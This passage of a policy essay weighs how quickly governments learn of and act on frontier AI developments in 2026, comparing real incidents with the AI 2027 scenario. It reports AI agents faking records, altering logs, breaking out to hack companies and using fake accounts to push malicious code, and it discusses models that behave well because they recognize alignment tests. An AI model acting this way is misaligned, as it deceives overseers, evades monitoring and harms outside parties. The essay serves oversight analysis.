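By far the longest delays with known dates were the months before anyone at the real labs noticed a break-in. *AI 2027* mostly leaves out this kind of delay. OpenBrain detects the theft of Agent-2 almost at once, and its researchers notice signs of misalignment in Agent-4 within the month. The Sable scenario comes closest to the real cases, because Sable's developer has nothing to report. Unlike Sable, the real models weren't hiding a plan from their developers. Anthropic found no attempts at concealment in its cases, though Casar writes that investigators caught some of OpenAI's agents faking records and trying to alter logs.

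### The cases nobody can count

These episodes are known because somebody disclosed them, so they are a poor sample. In July, KQED reported that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers hadn't disclosed anything like the OpenAI incident, and warned that this didn't prove they had nothing to disclose. Meta confirmed its case within weeks. Google followed in September, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

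Most of the disclosures followed from earlier ones. Hugging Face noticed an intruder, and within three weeks OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all confirmed break-ins. Anthropic's victims hadn't noticed the break-ins themselves, so if Hugging Face's security had been worse, the public might have heard about some of these cases much later or not at all.

The same problem affects the measured delays. A delay can be measured only once it has ended, so the tables omit any model that was still secret in December 2026, however long officials had been unaware of it. An average of the known delays would therefore probably be too short. On the other hand, if a lab briefed officials about a model and neither side ever disclosed the briefing, the government knew more than the public record suggests.

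Better estimates would require counting all the cases, including the undisclosed ones. In his September 2 letter, Casar asked OpenAI how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorized boundary, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone. He had first asked in August, but OpenAI's reply gave neither number.

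## Could officials understand a report and act on it in time?

An official who receives a report about an unreleased model has to judge whether the report is accurate, and someone with authority then has to decide what to do. The lab keeps working in the meantime, so officials can end up deciding about a model the lab has already replaced.

### Who would read the report?

Five of the 50 officials in *AI 2027*'s silo come from the US AI Safety Institute, the only agency represented there that exists to test AI models. The institute's real-world successor, CAISI, took on more work in 2026. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that while officials were still discussing the June executive order, Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give the government early access to their models, and CAISI would review them. CAISI relies on such promises because no federal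 law requires a lab to hand over a model.

The National Security Agency has more authority under the June order because its director decides which models count as covered frontier models. Platformer reports that the agency was also using Mythos itself to search for flaws in Microsoft products. UK AISI, like CAISI, depends on agreements with the labs.

The order gave US agencies new tasks, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources agencies will have for technical work such as the classified benchmark. The order does tell the government to expand hiring through the US Tech Force program, but only for cybersecurity specialists, who may know little about how to tell whether a model is deceiving its developers. Richmond's *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* reports that the Pentagon, by contrast, has asked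 for $58.5 billion for AI and a related command system in fiscal year 2027. Of that, $46 billion is for what the department calls a sovereign AI Arsenal and for using frontier models.

A serious study of a lab may not need a large staff. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 27 weeks of work for one person. The five officials in *AI 2027*'s silo could do the same amount of work in less than six weeks if they were as skilled as METR's staff and OpenBrain gave them similar data. *AI 2027* doesn't specify whether they get such data.

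### Should intelligence agencies do the testing?

The June order moved part of model evaluation from a civilian standards body toward the intelligence agencies. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works on policy at OpenAI, thinks this is a mistake. On a podcast that Richmond summarizes, he warned that classified testing could lead to "a potentially very bad future where access to frontier models is gated." A few government institutions would then decide who could use the best AI, which he considers dangerous for civil liberties. He also said that roughly 15 people were improvising the government's AI policy without much knowledge of AI. That figure is his own impression. For comparison, *AI 2027* gives the White House 15 places in its silo.

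Ball's employer has an interest in this question because the government had asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6. But his worry about concentrated power doesn't depend on who pays him, and Richmond reports that he has also criticized earlier administrations.

There is a reasonable case for having the National Security Agency test models. Finding flaws in software is already part of its job, and only people with clearances can test a model against classified networks, as intelligence agencies did with Mythos. Keeping a benchmark secret also makes it harder for labs to train their models on it, and keeps foreign spies from using it to learn which models are most worth stealing. But the Congressional Research Service points out that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems gives attackers another target.

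These advantages help an intelligence agency assess hacking, but not measure how much AI speeds up research or recognize a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift in federal policy from AI safety, which includes alignment, to AI security, which means protecting AI from outside threats. If the National Security Agency tests for hacking and nobody in government has the staff or data to look into research speedups or deceptive models, officials will know most about hacking, which they already take seriously.

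Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. When METR publishes a review of a lab's safety report, other researchers can dispute it, but only people with clearances can dispute the results of a classified test.

### What can an agency test for itself?

| Question | What testers can learn from the model | What they need from the lab |
|---|---|---|
| How well can it hack? | Most of the answer | The version staff use, without its safeguards |
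| How much does it speed up research? | How well it does research tasks | Progress of internal models, use of computing power, staff interviews |
| Is it misaligned? | How it behaves in tests | Records of how it behaves in daily work |

The research speed-up is hard to measure because it depends on the whole company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from METR saying that Anthropic gave it data on both main stages of training, the computing power used in each area, the scores of internal models, and forecasts for a future model. An agency with access to only the finished model would not have this information.

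Simpler evidence is easy to misread. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. But METR (2026) cautions elsewhere that the amount of code is hard to translate into research productivity. In a survey at Anthropic, only four of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it, but a sample that small can't establish much.

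A different weakness of misalignment tests is that the model may notice them. In November 2026, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. According to METR's summary, recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. A model may therefore behave well in an alignment test because it has recognized the test.

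UK AISI has had to deal with this problem. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when the institute tested Mythos 5, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in these tests and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models realizing they were being tested. The answer matters for policy because better training would be a reason to trust the newer models, whereas test awareness would be a reason to trust the results less.

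Records of real use avoid some of this difficulty, but there are far too many for people to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for break-ins that was widened to 481 million records. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for closer review, which Claude carried out. At one minute per record, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to review those 9.2 million, and five officials would need about 15. An agency with full access to a lab's records would have to use AI to search them, and might have to use the lab's own models. OpenBrain, the fictional lab in *AI 2027*, likewise uses older models to watch newer ones because people can't keep up.

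### What METR could and couldn't conclude

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are good evidence of what skilled readers can learn from a lab's account of itself. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of a weak staff survey. METR then wrote an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. The review process seems to have improved the report.

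In October, three METR staff reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, working only from the internal version (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it but did neither, and they kept all their conclusions.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples missing from the public version.

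An official who read only that METR agreed the risk was low would have missed the most useful part, which is that the risk was low because the models' abilities were limited. That reason is temporary, since Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable. If Anthropic had instead been able to show that its models were aligned, the conclusion might have held for somewhat stronger models of the same kind. As it stands, officials would need a new assessment for each substantial improvement.

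The review appeared 97 days after the date it assessed, when Anthropic had already published a system card for a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. A government agency working from the same document would have faced the same problem, and an agency that received only the summary California requires would have had less information.

METR got much more information for its study of research speed, including internal data. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress, but that this explanation doesn't fit once internal models are included. He adds that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. If full-time researchers can be surprised by a lab's internal figures, officials who rely on public ones probably will be too.

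METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Officials who want a definite answer before acting may not get one even with complete access to the evidence.

Access improved again in the autumn. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a six-person METR team company computers, desks and almost the same use of internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic has no veto over the team's published risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. This arrangement is closer to what an agency would need than anything the federal order provides, but Anthropic offered it voluntarily, and METR is a private body with no duty to brief the government.

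### How much progress does a delay hide?

The cost of a delay depends on how fast the lab is moving. The progress multiplier gives a rough estimate:

hidden algorithmic progress = delay × progress multiplier

The result is the time the lab would have needed to make the same progress without AI. In *AI 2027* the multiplier is 4 in March 2027, 10 in June and 50 in September. The table applies those values to the reporting periods in the state laws.

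| Delay | At 4× | At 10× | At 50× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 12 days | 1 month | 5 months |
| 15 days | 2 months | 5 months | 2 years |
| 3 months | 12 months | 30 months | 12.5 years |

The three-month figures apply to an official on the day before the next report arrives. The official would be nearly up to date just after reading a report, if the lab had written it that day. The average gap over the whole period is about half as large.

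The formula also uses a constant multiplier, but the multiplier rises during a takeoff. In *AI 2027*, it goes from 10 in June to 25 in August. An official who heard nothing during those three months would miss 45 to 60 months of algorithmic progress, depending on July's multiplier. Multiplying three months by June's multiplier gives only 30 months.

The numbers are smaller for total progress, because computing power keeps growing at its normal rate. A multiplier of 10 speeds up total progress only about fivefold, so a three-month delay hides about 15 months' worth of it. With a multiplier of 50, the same delay hides a little over six years' worth.

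Research also runs into diminishing returns. *AI 2027* gives the example of a lab with a multiplier of 100. If the cost of training a model like GPT-4 had been halving every year, it would now halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before progress leveled off. If the same ceiling applied at a multiplier of 50, the lab would reach it in roughly five to ten weeks. The table's figure of 12.5 years would then overstate the lab's progress, but officials on a three-month schedule could still miss all of it.

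### How fast were the labs moving in late 2026?

The best evidence is about Anthropic. METR estimates that the company's scores on a broad index of capabilities have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This fits METR's overall judgment, reported by Bot Mutiny, that the pace has about doubled, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the speedup.

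These figures describe total progress, so they need converting before they can go into the formula. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, as METR tentatively guesses, it has raised Anthropic's total pace to about 1.8 times the earlier one. If, as *AI 2027* assumes, algorithms provide half of progress and computing power grows as before, algorithms would have to be improving about 2.6 times as fast to produce that total. The same steps give a multiplier of about 1.5 at METR's low figure and 4.2 at its high one.

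This conversion is crude because METR's earlier period already included some help from AI, and the split between algorithms and computing power may have changed since 2025. But it suggests that in late 2026 a three-month delay hid about eight months of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, and a 15-day delay hid a little over five weeks. Even the high figure is close to the 4× column of the table.

Other labs may be slower. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny lists two explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier scores were too low, METR has probably overestimated the acceleration.

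In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). An internal index of what its models could do had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The index bears more directly on takeoff than the 88% figure does, because it measures results. A lab could keep people involved in nearly every code change while making those changes much faster.

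A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. His remark seems to contradict the October report, but both could be true. If research is getting harder, a lab might need more help from AI to keep improving at a steady rate. The situation might also have changed between October and November. The October report deserves more weight on speed because it gives measurements, though Google chose which ones to publish.

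OpenAI's data appears to show a much sharper change. In November the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models, which measures how well each one predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). OpenAI measured the loss on samples of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and roughly seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year, after a break in the trend in February 2026.

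It would be a mistake to put a seven into the formula, because the loss can also fall when a lab trains a larger model, which is not algorithmic progress. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. This explanation doesn't require AI to have sped up anything. gw doesn't claim to have proved it, but it fits the timing of the break and is a good reason for caution.

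Kaplan explains that loss also leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Officials watching only the loss would have missed that improvement. In 2026 the opposite happened, and the loss showed a sharp break while two capability indexes did not. One hypothesis for this mismatch, which METR suggested on December 5, is that models may differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

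Progress can also speed up without AI doing research. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These were a new kind of model that people could have invented without help from AI.

On balance, a multiplier between 2 and 3 fits Anthropic best, and there isn't enough evidence to give one for OpenAI or Google. The figure may be hard to keep current. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

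The break in OpenAI's loss dates from February, but the public didn't see the data until nine months later. Part of the delay was unavoidable, because nobody could have recognized a new trend from the first model alone. But OpenAI had the later results as they came in, and outsiders didn't. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist hesitated to publish because the figures would show competitors where the company stood, then decided that shared safety measures were more urgent.

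### From knowing to deciding

In 2026, the people who understood the models best usually couldn't act on what they knew. During the June dispute over Anthropic's models, CAISI's Chris Fall was holding technical meetings in Washington while his superior, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had authority over export controls, was abroad at the G7 summit. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) recounts that Amazon took its warning to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing. He seems to have mattered because companies trusted him.

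Officials also disagreed about who was responsible. Axios reported that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Two of the White House's main AI advisers had left or were leaving, and so was Cairncross's head of policy. Earlier in the year, one group of officials was phasing out Anthropic's models over six months while another was trying to get agencies more access to them. A lab with an alarming discovery to report might not have known which official to contact.

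The decisions themselves took between a day and two months. The table shows how much algorithmic progress a lab would make in the time each one took, using the rough late-2026 multiplier and two later multipliers from *AI 2027*.

| Decision in 2026 | Time taken | At 2.6× | At 10× | At 50× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing Anthropic's models offline after Amazon's call | 1 day | 3 days | 10 days | 7 weeks |
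| Clearing GPT-5.6 for general release | At least 13 days | 5 weeks | 4 months | 21 months |
| Ending the order against Anthropic | 18 days | 7 weeks | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| Signing the executive order after the Mythos warnings | At least 65 days | 5.5 months | 21 months | 9 years |

The executive order gave agencies another 60 days to set up the benchmark and the voluntary framework, so the government's planned response to Mythos would have taken at least four months in all. That is fast for a government, and it may be fast enough for the pace of AI progress in late 2026. But at a multiplier of 10, the lab would make more than three years of algorithmic progress in that time.

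Officials' quickest decision, to force two products offline, was also their crudest. They could do it within a day because they had a specific complaint and a legal tool that needed only one signature. They then took 18 days to work out the terms for bringing the products back. A report about misalignment would probably be less specific than Amazon's, and officials would have to weigh it against the lab's assurances.

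None of these decisions stopped a lab from using a model for its own research, although the order against Anthropic required licenses for the company's foreign staff. Officials who learned that an internal model was dangerous would have had no recent example to follow. The President might use the Defense Production Act or contracts, and either could lead to a court fight. Congress could demand information. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and says legislators should want to see METR's full study. A subpoena would give them the missing evidence, but they would then find it as ambiguous as METR did.

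Officials in *AI 2027* try to save time by agreeing with OpenBrain, in August 2027, on an emergency system for shutting down data centers where anyone detects something suspicious. When the memo about Agent-4 becomes public two months later, the Oversight Committee still has to decide whether the evidence is serious enough to justify stopping.
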